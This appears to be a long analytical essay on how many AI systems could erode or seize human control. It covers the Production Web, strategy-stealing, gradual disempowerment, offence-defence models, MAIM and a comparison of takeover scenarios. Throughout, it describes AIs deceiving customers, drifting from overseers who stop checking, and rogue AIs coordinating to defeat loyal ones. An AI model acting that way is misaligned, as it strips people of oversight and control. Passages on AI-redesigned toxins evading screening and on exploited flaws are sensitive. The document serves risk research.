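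Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when an AI keeps the board happy while drifting further from what the board wants. If an AI takes someone's property and won't give it back when asked, the owner might have prevented this by checking on the AI every day, though that would have slowed it down. But an AI that needs such checks to stay honest is misaligned.

Critch also worried about small faults adding up. An AI with a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous mistake at each decision has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, and almost no chance of getting through a million. But this assumes that nobody corrects the AI, and an AI that was trying to help would presumably help people find its faults.

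Another participant suggested a case where nearly aligned AIs do terrible damage. Two AIs each put 90% weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. Each has learned to play the best response to the other, and the only stable result is a ruthless competition that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. The participant doubted this would happen, because an AI that did what its users would approve of would not play that way, and AIs this bad at bargaining might also be bad at gaining resources.

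It is also unclear why the automated chief executives wouldn't arrange the agreement that all the boards want. Critch thinks AIs would find it easier to bargain over simple goals like production than over something as hard to specify as protecting human values. He suggests that the parts of rival societies devoted to production could cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked how this would work for, say, American and Chinese widget makers. An American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the first.

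Christiano is right about the story as Critch first told it, because by the end the companies don't stop when people want them to. But Critch explains well how companies could reach that point. A board might knowingly accept less control over its AI because it fears its rivals more, and an honest warning wouldn't necessarily change its mind.

The two also disagreed about how large the danger was. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman, who had argued that honest advisers would warn governments in time, thought that reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the risk.

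### A small cost or a growing one

Much of this dispute comes down to whether keeping human values costs a company or country a fixed amount or holds back its growth every year. Suppose two groups start out equal, and only one of them accepts constraints to protect human values. If the constrained group grows by a factor of 1 + *g* each year and its rival by 1 + *h*, the constrained group's share of their combined resources after *t* years is

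1 / (1 + ((1 + *h*) / (1 + *g*))<sup>*t*</sup>)

If the constrained group instead loses a fraction *c* of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share stays at (1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*). The table compares a one-off loss of 3% with growing 30% a year while the rival grows 33%.

| Years | Share with slower growth | Share after a one-off loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| 10 | 44.3% | 49.2% |
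| 30 | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 49.2% |

The slower group loses influence even though, after 30 years, it has about 2,600 times the wealth it started with. Its shrinking share becomes dangerous only if the faster group can take its wealth or ruin something both depend on, such as the atmosphere. This is why Christiano thought most of the harm from competition would come from war, insecure property rights or a race into space.

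He also thought the growth gap would be small. In his example, one person saves 95% of their income while other people save 99% on average. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case.) Taxes usually move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

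Shulman has made a similar argument about two civilisations colonising space. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it waits to create happy lives until it has reached the furthest galaxies. Its probes must carry slightly longer instructions, which might leave them a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of 10 billion light-years. Shulman accepts that even this handicap would eventually be decisive if there were always more galaxies to reach. But because the universe is expanding, only a limited number are within reach. So even a disadvantage that keeps growing may be harmless if it is small enough and the competition ends.

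Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when companies that ignored human values might get ahead quickly.

As AI improves, it may become harder to keep people in charge even as it becomes easier to keep them alive. If feeding everyone takes 1% of output today, it would take only 0.01% of the output of an economy 100 times as large. But suppose an AI takes nine days to prepare a decision and people take one day to check it, so checking takes 10% of the total time. If the AI becomes nine times as fast, checking takes half the total time, and each further speedup increases that share.

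That makes the dispute about check-ins important. If an AI can be trusted to follow a board's general wishes, the board can meet once a year and lose very little. If the AI drifts from those wishes without constant checking, oversight becomes a relatively greater burden as the AI improves, and anyone who insists on it will be at a competitive disadvantage. Another participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that Critch imagined the checks staying fairly easy, while Christiano expected them to get much harder as AIs became more capable.

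A one-off delay can also be decisive if the first company to reach some threshold wins everything. Suppose a careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from six months behind a careless rival to six months ahead. If it spends three months on safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 25%.

### Copying the ruthless strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason for optimism. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes do at least as well as an opponent by copying the opponent's strategy. If people with aligned AIs start with 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AIs have 1%, the people can use their share as effectively as the misaligned AIs use theirs, so they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. In the Production Web, a company that wants to benefit its owners could build factories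 as fast as one that wants only to build factories, then pay its owners later.

Christiano called this an assumption because it has exceptions. The aligned AIs might be less capable if alignment is difficult. An enemy can threaten or manipulate their owners, who need food and clean air, whereas a misaligned AI may have nobody to protect. People may also care too little about the long term and spend their resources now, or hand them to a misaligned AI because they think it's a good idea.

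Some strategies may be available only to AIs with simple goals. If developers find it much easier to train an AI to make money than to improve people's lives, an AI that pursues only money will have an advantage, as in *What failure looks like*. Dai objected that letting people correct an AI could also put it at a disadvantage, because people make mistakes and an obedient AI might have to act on them. Christiano answered that a person could ask for something flexible, such as gaining resources while keeping the person in control, and leave the AI to work out how.

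This answer works best for people who know what they want to keep, and less well for the boards in Critch's story, which choose to give up control to keep up with competitors.

### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs with selfish traits. Evolution can happen without genes if individuals vary, traits pass from one generation to the next, and some variants spread more than others. AIs could meet all three conditions. Developers build many different models and base new models on successful old ones, and customers use some models far more than others.

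Hendrycks thinks competition between companies and armies would favour AIs that replace human workers, gain power and deceive people when it helps. An AI that stops to ask permission may lose business to one that doesn't. This can happen without any AI intending it or any developer wanting a selfish AI.

How fast this happens depends on how big the advantage is. Suppose 1% of AIs are ruthless, and each generation they spread 10% more than the others. They would make up half the population after about 48 generations, or four years if a generation lasts a month. But if people detected and removed enough ruthless AIs to cancel the 10% advantage, the ruthless share would not grow.

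Selection among AIs differs from natural selection in the wild because people do much of the selecting, as breeders do with dogs. Most customers don't want an AI that lies to them, but they can only reject faults they can see, and an AI that deceives its customers well may sell better than an honest one. Shulman points out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so an AI's goals could survive far more rounds of copying than an animal's genes. But error correction doesn't prevent most of the variation Hendrycks describes, which comes from developers building new models.

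The argument therefore gives reasons to expect some misaligned AIs and to think they might spread. If intent alignment were cheap and customers could recognise it, the same process would spread aligned AIs instead. Critch also noted work showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader version of this worry, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a belief dies out if it kills everyone who holds it. As AIs replace people in these roles, that need disappears, and voting and shopping may not be enough to keep these institutions serving people. The changes could also reinforce each other, because rich companies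 can influence laws, and new laws can change what people think is normal. The final loss of control would be permanent, even if no AI ever suddenly seized power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the point about culture but argues that the most convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AIs or end with a small group of humans in charge. Even if human labour becomes worthless, some people will still own the companies and computers. If AIs earn no wages, all income will go to those owners. If they do, competition from new copies may push wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax anything left over. So most people might lose their economic power, but the owners wouldn't.

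On politics, the critic argues, much as Shulman did, that honest AI advisers would warn the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Handing decisions to aligned AIs could also be good for people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Because the process is slow, people could wait to see which problems appear, then use AI to help fix them.

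Defenders reply that ownership may not protect people as well as it seems. An ordinary saver can buy a fund that holds shares in every large listed company, but much of the new wealth might go to unlisted ones. A government that no longer needs its citizens might stop protecting their property. Giving everyone an AI to represent their interests might not help either, if each citizen's AI is weak and the state runs thousands of strong ones that can out-argue it.

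An intent-aligned AI could also make the problem worse while being completely honest. Suppose it tells a company that it can build a successor that would make the company much more competitive and has a 90% chance of being aligned. The company agrees because its rivals are doing the same. If the company keeps accepting those odds, one of the successors will probably turn out misaligned before long. This seems like the strongest reply, because in this case honest advice and ordinary competition lead to misalignment. The resulting catastrophe would then involve misaligned AIs.

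In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argued that technical success wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows what to do with it and people close to AI development overestimate how much control they have. Another replied that corrigibility, meaning that people can correct their AIs, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would let each owner change course, but it wouldn't make the owners agree on one.

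The critic also tries to build the strongest version of the argument. It describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller companies selling adapted models. The AIs are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and people who use them get ahead. Users come to believe it is fine for AIs to spend some resources on their own preferences, even if that means making paperclips. They stop caring about what happens 20 years from now and prefer AIs that don't warn them about it. People who do care start fewer AI companies, so they own a smaller share of the economy each year.

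That version depends on AIs staying slightly misaligned for a long time. The critic doubts they would, because people would put millions of very capable AIs to work on alignment. Fairly well-aligned AIs should make steady progress, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, in which case the risk is ordinary power-seeking. But even when developers know how to build the most honest AI, people may not choose it, because an AI that flatters its users could outsell one that tells them they are making a mistake.

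*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to a different assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment, for example, could cause political unrest or a collapse in spending, and either might stop AI development while people still ran most of the infrastructure. An interruption might not help, though, since a government in crisis might try to restore order by giving AIs more authority.

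### Developers under pressure

AI companies' behaviour gives some support to Critch's account of boards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Two months earlier, Google had dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership.

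Both decisions fit the pattern in which each company would prefer a stricter standard if everyone kept to it. When companies relax their safeguards because a competitor has, one careless company can lower everyone's standards. But the same rule could also discourage cuts, because a company has less to gain from cutting its safeguards if its rivals have promised to match them. A government that enforced one standard for all companies would remove the excuse that a competitor had relaxed first. Regulators could watch each leading developer, since there are few of them.

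Neither example involves an aligned AI becoming misaligned. People relaxed the rules and could tighten them again, whereas the boards in Critch's story eventually lose the ability to do so.

### Where the Production Web belongs

The Production Web as Critch wrote it probably doesn't belong to the aligned case, because obedient AIs would probably prevent the catastrophe. When water began to run out, owners would tell their companies to stop using it, and the companies would obey. A company that stopped alone might lose business to the others, so the owners would still need an agreement. But they would have a strong reason to reach one, because their lives would be at risk, and honest AIs would help them negotiate.

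The story therefore mostly explains how misaligned AIs acting separately could cause a catastrophe. Competition gives people a reason to use AIs they can't fully trust and to stop checking them. Because it could affect many companies at once, it also helps explain why so many AIs would be misaligned in the same period.

Obedient AIs could still contribute to a disaster without anyone using force. Suppose ten countries can each build an industry that earns the builder 10 but causes pollution costing every country 2. A country that builds alone gains 8, so its AI may advise it to build. If all ten build, each earns 10 but loses 20. This is a bargaining failure between principals, like the wars in the aligned case. It would kill everyone only if leaders ignored accurate warnings as the damage got worse, or discovered the damage too late to reverse it. It seems more likely that people with no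 say over the AIs would suffer while the owners protected themselves.

The best candidate for a separate route involves AIs whose principal is a company, because what is good for a company may be bad for everyone who owns it. One participant in the 2021 discussion gave the example of a company that raises its share price by doing something that poisons its own shareholders. Normally the shareholders could vote to stop it. But suppose company A's AI votes on most of the shares in company B, and B's AI votes on most of the shares in A. Each AI faithfully follows its company's written purpose, and no person has the authority to change either one. Humans could lose control of both companies without a war or a disobedient AI. For this to happen across the whole economy, people would have to create many such arrangements and governments would have to keep enforcing them. The simplest protection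 is therefore a law requiring every company's AI to answer to people who can change its instructions.

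## The balance between attack and defence

A rogue AI or a reckless government is more dangerous when attacking is easy. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending against attacks. It affects how many AIs have to be misaligned before humans lose control, and how much a government gains by attacking first.

One way to measure the balance is in money. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, but a wall twice as long may keep everyone out. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a string of forts that France hadn't extended along the Belgian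 border, partly because of the cost. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have done better.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *a* of them at random, and a defender finds and fixes *d* of them, also at random. On average, the number of flaws the attacker can still use is

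*a*(1 − *d* / *N*)

The table shows what happens when a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. Unlike their model, the last column also assumes that users install only half of the fixes.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

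When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more searching helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. As both armies grow, the attacker can at first break through weak points more easily, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front.

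If users install only half the fixes, defenders never gain the advantage. Better AI tools for finding flaws might therefore help attackers for as long as people are slow to update their software.

The pattern also depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, which may be impossible against missiles. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles, the defender fires 10 interceptors, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target. On average, one missile gets through. If each side fires 1,000, about 100 get through. The defender can't solve this just by adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but think defence might eventually win against swarms of drones, since defending drones can hover and coordinate their movements. They leave attacks with germs to future work.

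Their software model assumes that developers add no new flaws during the search, which favours the defender. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which favours the attacker. If both sides use similar AIs, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the defender will fix more of those the attacker would have used. The similarity that makes AIs unreliable guards of each other could therefore help the defender here.

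### How many AIs have to go wrong

Suppose five developers each have one AI, and all five AIs are equally powerful. If attackers need more than four times the defenders' strength to win, all five have to go rogue before humans lose, because four against one isn't enough. If attackers need only slightly more strength than the defenders, three rogue AIs are enough. If an attacker can beat defenders who are four times as strong, one rogue AI is enough.

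The table shows the chance that enough AIs are misaligned for humans to lose, if each AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned. In the middle row, there is an even chance that the five AIs all turn out alike and an even chance that they are independent.

| | All five must fail | Three are enough | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.24% | 16% | 83% |
| Partly correlated failures | 15% | 23% | 57% |
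| Perfectly correlated failures | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The actual risk would be lower, because a misaligned AI might decide not to seek power. But the table shows how much the argument for catastrophe depends on the balance between attack and defence. If defence is strong and failures are independent, there is almost no chance that enough AIs will be misaligned to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who expects a catastrophe even though defence is strong has to explain why the failures would be correlated.

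Coordination also matters more when defence is strong. Three rogue AIs that fight together outnumber the two loyal ones. If they attack separately, each must fight both loyal AIs by itself and will probably lose. With strong defence, rogue AIs therefore have to join forces or be so numerous that hardly any loyal AIs are left to stop them.

When offence is strong, one rogue AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, so humans are safer if the AIs tend to be aligned or misaligned together. Five independent AIs give five chances for something to go wrong, while five that always turn out alike give only one. Variety among developers therefore reduces the risk when defence is strong but increases it when offence is strong.

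Strong offence is dangerous even if all five AIs are aligned, because it gives their principals a reason to strike first. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that states feel more threatened and are more inclined to attack preventively when attacking is easier. *Against racing to AGI* gives a nuclear example. If AI could locate a country's missiles and submarines, a rival might hope to destroy them all before the country could retaliate. A government that believed a rival could do this, even wrongly, might keep its weapons ready to launch immediately.

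*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage. When defence is very strong, states can deter attacks cheaply. When offence is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. In between, states have to buy a lot of weapons, and any wars they fight are large. This may be true of ordinary wars, but even a short war is catastrophic if the first attack kills most of a country's people or puts the winner in power permanently.

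Strong defence can also work against humans, because they would sometimes need to attack. If a rogue AI has taken over a data centre, or a dictator has taken over a country, people have to overcome its defences to get it back. Because strong defence protects whoever already holds power, it helps humans most while they still control most of what needs defending.

### When one AI has a head start

The five AIs in the example all exist at once, but in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model one AI arrives first. It wins outright if its attack takes less time than its lead over its rival plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. Strong offence therefore also makes a single winner more likely. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first AI wins however small its lead is.

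Their two numerical examples treat each of the three times as uncertain, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around its average. In the first example, which gave a single winner a probability of about 1, the attacker finishes 57 units early on average. The standard deviation of that margin, which measures how much it typically varies, is only about 3.3 units, so the second AI has almost no chance. In the second example, which gave a probability of about 0.003, the attacker finishes 12 units too late on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 units.

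These probabilities are extreme partly because the examples assume very little uncertainty. If each of the three times in the second example had a standard deviation of 10, the first AI would win about 24% of the time. Nobody has measured the real times, so estimates of the real probabilities should be much less extreme.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider AIs that choose whether to attack. If an AI would lose very little from a failed attack, even a small chance of winning may justify attacking. But an AI that doesn't know whether it is first has more reason to defend itself, since a rival might already be preparing an attack. Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive. An AI with an independent 90% chance of beating each of four rivals in time has only a 66% chance of beating them all, and it may have to divide its resources between the attacks.

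The model leaves out human efforts to detect and shut down dangerous AIs. It also assumes that a rival survives if it finishes its defence in time and is permanently disempowered if it doesn't, although real defences often work partially. The lag could also shrink suddenly if a rival stole the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cyber security, where level 5 means a company can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

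### Cyber security in 2026

Both attackers and defenders now use AI to find software flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm's engineers used OpenAI's models to check important free software. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes. But the software's maintainers, already overstretched, had to separate the real flaws from plausible false alarms. OpenAI says finding flaws used to be the bottleneck, but the number of flaws now overwhelms defenders.

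A major test came in October, with two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and their official severity score was 9.2 out of 10. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of an OpenAI model. Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. This suggests that AI-assisted searches tend to find the same flaws, as defenders would hope. But an attacker with similar tools could also have found them while PHP's developers were still preparing a fix.

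PHP released a fix for the PHP2Shell flaws on 21 October, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October. According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), details of the flaws leaked on 20 October, along with code demonstrating an attack. CrowdSec, which sells protection for websites, was running a temporary filter by the next morning, nearly four hours before the fix came out. In the meantime, European and British cyber security agencies advised organisations to take systems offline.

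By 25 October CrowdSec had recorded attempts to exploit PHP2Shell from 1,187 internet addresses, but half of those addresses had sent only one request. The attack code in circulation didn't work reliably on a standard PHP installation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. Trail of Bits had a much more reliable method but kept it private. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the American government.

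So the defenders did fairly well, but they were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That's hard to judge, because the emergency response may be partly why there was so little damage.

An earlier case went worse in July, when attackers were exploiting two flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on a large scale even though a fix was available. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* that AI had helped people find the flaws and work out how to exploit them, and that millions of sites might be exposed. This matches the last column of the flaw-finding table, where defenders find the flaws but too few users install the fixes.

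Both cases show that powerful attacks don't require secret technology, though they are weak evidence about whether an AI could take over the world by hacking. Calif used only generally available models, and thought its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. A rogue AI might have both the skill and the knowledge, and far more time to search than any human team.

### Biology

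Biological defence is slower than software defence. A software company can send a fix around the world in minutes, but Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine nearly 11 months after the virus's genome was published in 2020. An attacker also needs only one germ that spreads well, while defenders have to protect billions of people.

AI models already know a lot about viruses. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested models and expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. The experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

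Knowledge alone may not be enough to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. About 5% of those who could use AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and a misaligned AI could hire experts or use automated laboratories instead of relying on novices.

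As one defence, companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Many of the designs got past the screening. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

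Screening that catches 97% of designs may still not stop a persistent attacker. If each design independently has a 3% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the screening. Companies could prevent this by checking who their customers are and sharing information about suspicious orders, but only if nearly all companies take part, because an attacker can go to one that doesn't.

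### Favouring defence on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can shift the balance deliberately. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means developing technologies that help people protect themselves more quickly. Examples include cleaner indoor air, early warning of epidemics, and software that programmers can prove is free of certain flaws. He prefers defences that don't depend on a powerful central authority, which could itself become a danger. He argues that mountains have made it easier for people to stay free in places such as Switzerland.

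In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied this to the scenario in which Consensus-1 wipes out humanity. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if AI could cure diseases and transform industry by then, people should also have much better protection against germs.

He roughly estimates that, for airborne diseases, better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and isolation by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so these measures could bring that number down to one or fewer, which would stop an outbreak from growing.

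Unlike vaccines, such defences would work against germs that nobody has seen before. But people would have to install them in most buildings before an attack, and people have often been slow to do much easier things, such as updating WordPress. An attacker could also release a germ in many cities at once, so that it killed many people without spreading far. In the scenario, the AI has years to prepare and controls much of the economy, so it might be able to sabotage the defences or design a weapon that avoids them.

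Defences can also be hard to develop without helping attackers. An AI that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for a criminal, so the defender's only advantage may be getting access first. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for defenders who lack resources, according to Constantin. Clean air is a better candidate for defensive acceleration because it is very hard to use as a weapon.

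If defenders depend on AIs, defensive acceleration also requires those AIs to be trustworthy. In the example with five developers, an AI that runs the defences and then goes rogue moves its strength from the defenders to the attackers. Air filters and provably correct software don't have this problem, as long as people can check them without relying on the same AIs.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on attack instead. They expect that if one country tries to build superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project. A rival might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every country expects this, none will try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction,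 in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

MAIM could stop a government from gaining a decisive strategic advantage with an obedient AI, and could also stop a careless government from building a misaligned one. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that MAIM might buy time for research and negotiation, and that it deserves consideration if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seems close. But the paper also raises several objections to it.

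Sabotage might not stay secret or limited. An important AI project would have excellent security and could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own flaws. Even countries at war have rarely done severe, precisely targeted damage with cyberattacks. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, the only remaining threat would be missiles, and an attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

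This puts MAIM in conflict with defensive acceleration. Better cyber security makes it harder for a rogue AI to break into computers, but also harder for a rival government to stop a dangerous project without bombing it. Countries that wanted both would have to leave their own AI projects open to sabotage while protecting everything else, and would have little reason to trust that only governments would exploit those weaknesses.

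Progress in AI would also weaken the deterrent. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms and hardware cut that number by two-thirds every year. After four years, training one would take about 1,200 chips, which are much easier to hide. A government might then attack the wrong data centre, or attack because it wrongly suspected a secret project.

Deterrence also works only if governments believe their rivals would attack. A government that doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous or decisive may not expect its rivals to risk a war to prevent it, so it may go ahead with its project and be surprised by the attack. Nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness, but leaders know what nuclear weapons do. They would have to judge the danger of superintelligence before anyone had built it.

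Finally, MAIM might make misalignment more likely. Each country would want AIs that are good at watching and sabotaging its rivals, and AIs trained to fight powerful opponents could become more inclined to seek power. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that countries would probably train their AIs to favour national interests even without MAIM, so the size of this effect is unclear.

MAIM looks most useful as a temporary measure while governments negotiate limits they can verify. Inspectors who could count chips and check what data centres were training would reduce the risk of an attack based on a mistake. They would also let a government show that it wasn't building the kind of AI its rivals had threatened to destroy.

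## Which case the published arguments have assumed

Authors who argue that AI could end human control don't always specify how many AIs they mean, or whether those AIs would work together. Each case needs different premises, so an argument for one may do little to support another.

The main works include a 2022 essay on how AIs could defeat all of humanity, by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and a 2023 taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also include the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence for governments and whose second edition came out in February 2026.

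| Work | How many AIs cause the catastrophe? | Do they work together? | Aligned AIs serving rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | One in the main argument, many in a later chapter | Possibly, in the later chapter | Touched on |
| Christiano (2019) | Many | They don't need to | Not covered |
| Carlsmith (2021) | One or many | Left open | Set aside |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Hundreds of millions | Yes, by assumption | Not covered |
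| Critch and Russell (2023) | Any number | Left open | Covered |
| Bales and colleagues (2024) | One or many | Yes, if there are many | Set aside |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | One is enough | They don't need to | Not covered |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | One or more | Left open | Misuse has its own heading |

Critch and Russell come closest to giving the aligned case a category of its own. They sort risks by which people are responsible: a crowd of developers with nobody in charge, developers who misjudged how large or harmful an AI's effects would be, developers who didn't care, criminals, or states. A war between governments with obedient AIs fits the last category. But because they classify people's behaviour, they don't distinguish between misaligned AIs acting together and acting separately.

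### One AI that can easily win

Bostrom's main argument is about a single superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. His chapter on multipolar outcomes is mostly about economics. Machines that are cheap to copy do nearly all the work, wages fall below what a person needs to live on, and people who own no capital can't support themselves. Competition might also favour machines that work efficiently over machines that enjoy anything, so a hugely productive civilisation could contain nobody who benefits from it. Near the end of the chapter, Bostrom considers how a world with many powers might later come under one, either by treaty or because a group of copies with the same goals outcompetes everyone else.

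The chapter therefore contains pieces of all three cases. But it explores what a world with many powers might be like, and most of the book's argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on this chapter.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith reconstructs the argument he finds in Bostrom's book and in much of Yudkowsky's writing. He thinks the argument relies very heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily and in many different ways. In the usual versions, a single AI has this ability. Carlsmith says takeovers in which AIs need each other's help have received much less attention, and he considers this an important weak point.

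One of Bostrom's examples makes sense only if an AI can take over the world with almost no risk of failure. The AI has the task of making at least one paperclip, and it takes over the world so that it can repeatedly check that it has succeeded. If the AI is already 99.99% sure that the paperclip exists, taking over could raise its confidence by at most 0.01 percentage points. If the attempt also carried a 1% risk that humans would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the expected loss would be about 100 times the largest possible gain.

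An argument that a single all-powerful AI would seize power doesn't establish that five weaker AIs, each dependent on the others, would do the same.

In his 2025 essays, Carlsmith suggests that the focus on one overwhelmingly powerful AI may be why writers on AI risk paid so little attention to what an AI would gain or lose by going rogue. He says his own 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of this, though it didn't assume there would be only one AI.

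Yudkowsky and Soares still openly rely on the older premise. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, and they illustrate this with a story about a single AI called Sable. If they are right about what one such AI could do, the number of other AIs hardly matters unless those AIs could stop it. They avoid the difficulties about coordination, but someone who doubts that one AI could defeat the rest of the world, including its other AIs, has little reason to accept their argument.

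### Seven scenarios compared

By 2021 there were so many AI takeover scenarios that people had trouble telling them apart. Clarke and Martin compared seven of them. They defined a takeover as a situation where AIs with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition excludes wars between people whose AIs obey them.

| Scenario | Progress | AIs that take over | Type of misalignment |
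|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
| Soft take-off | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

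In "brain in a box", the story most people remember from *Superintelligence*, one AI becomes vastly more capable while the world is still much like today's. Critch's flash economy is a version of the Production Web that takes little more than a year. In Kokotajlo's soft take-off story, many AIs improve together until one buys more computing power, pulls ahead and can defeat all the others.

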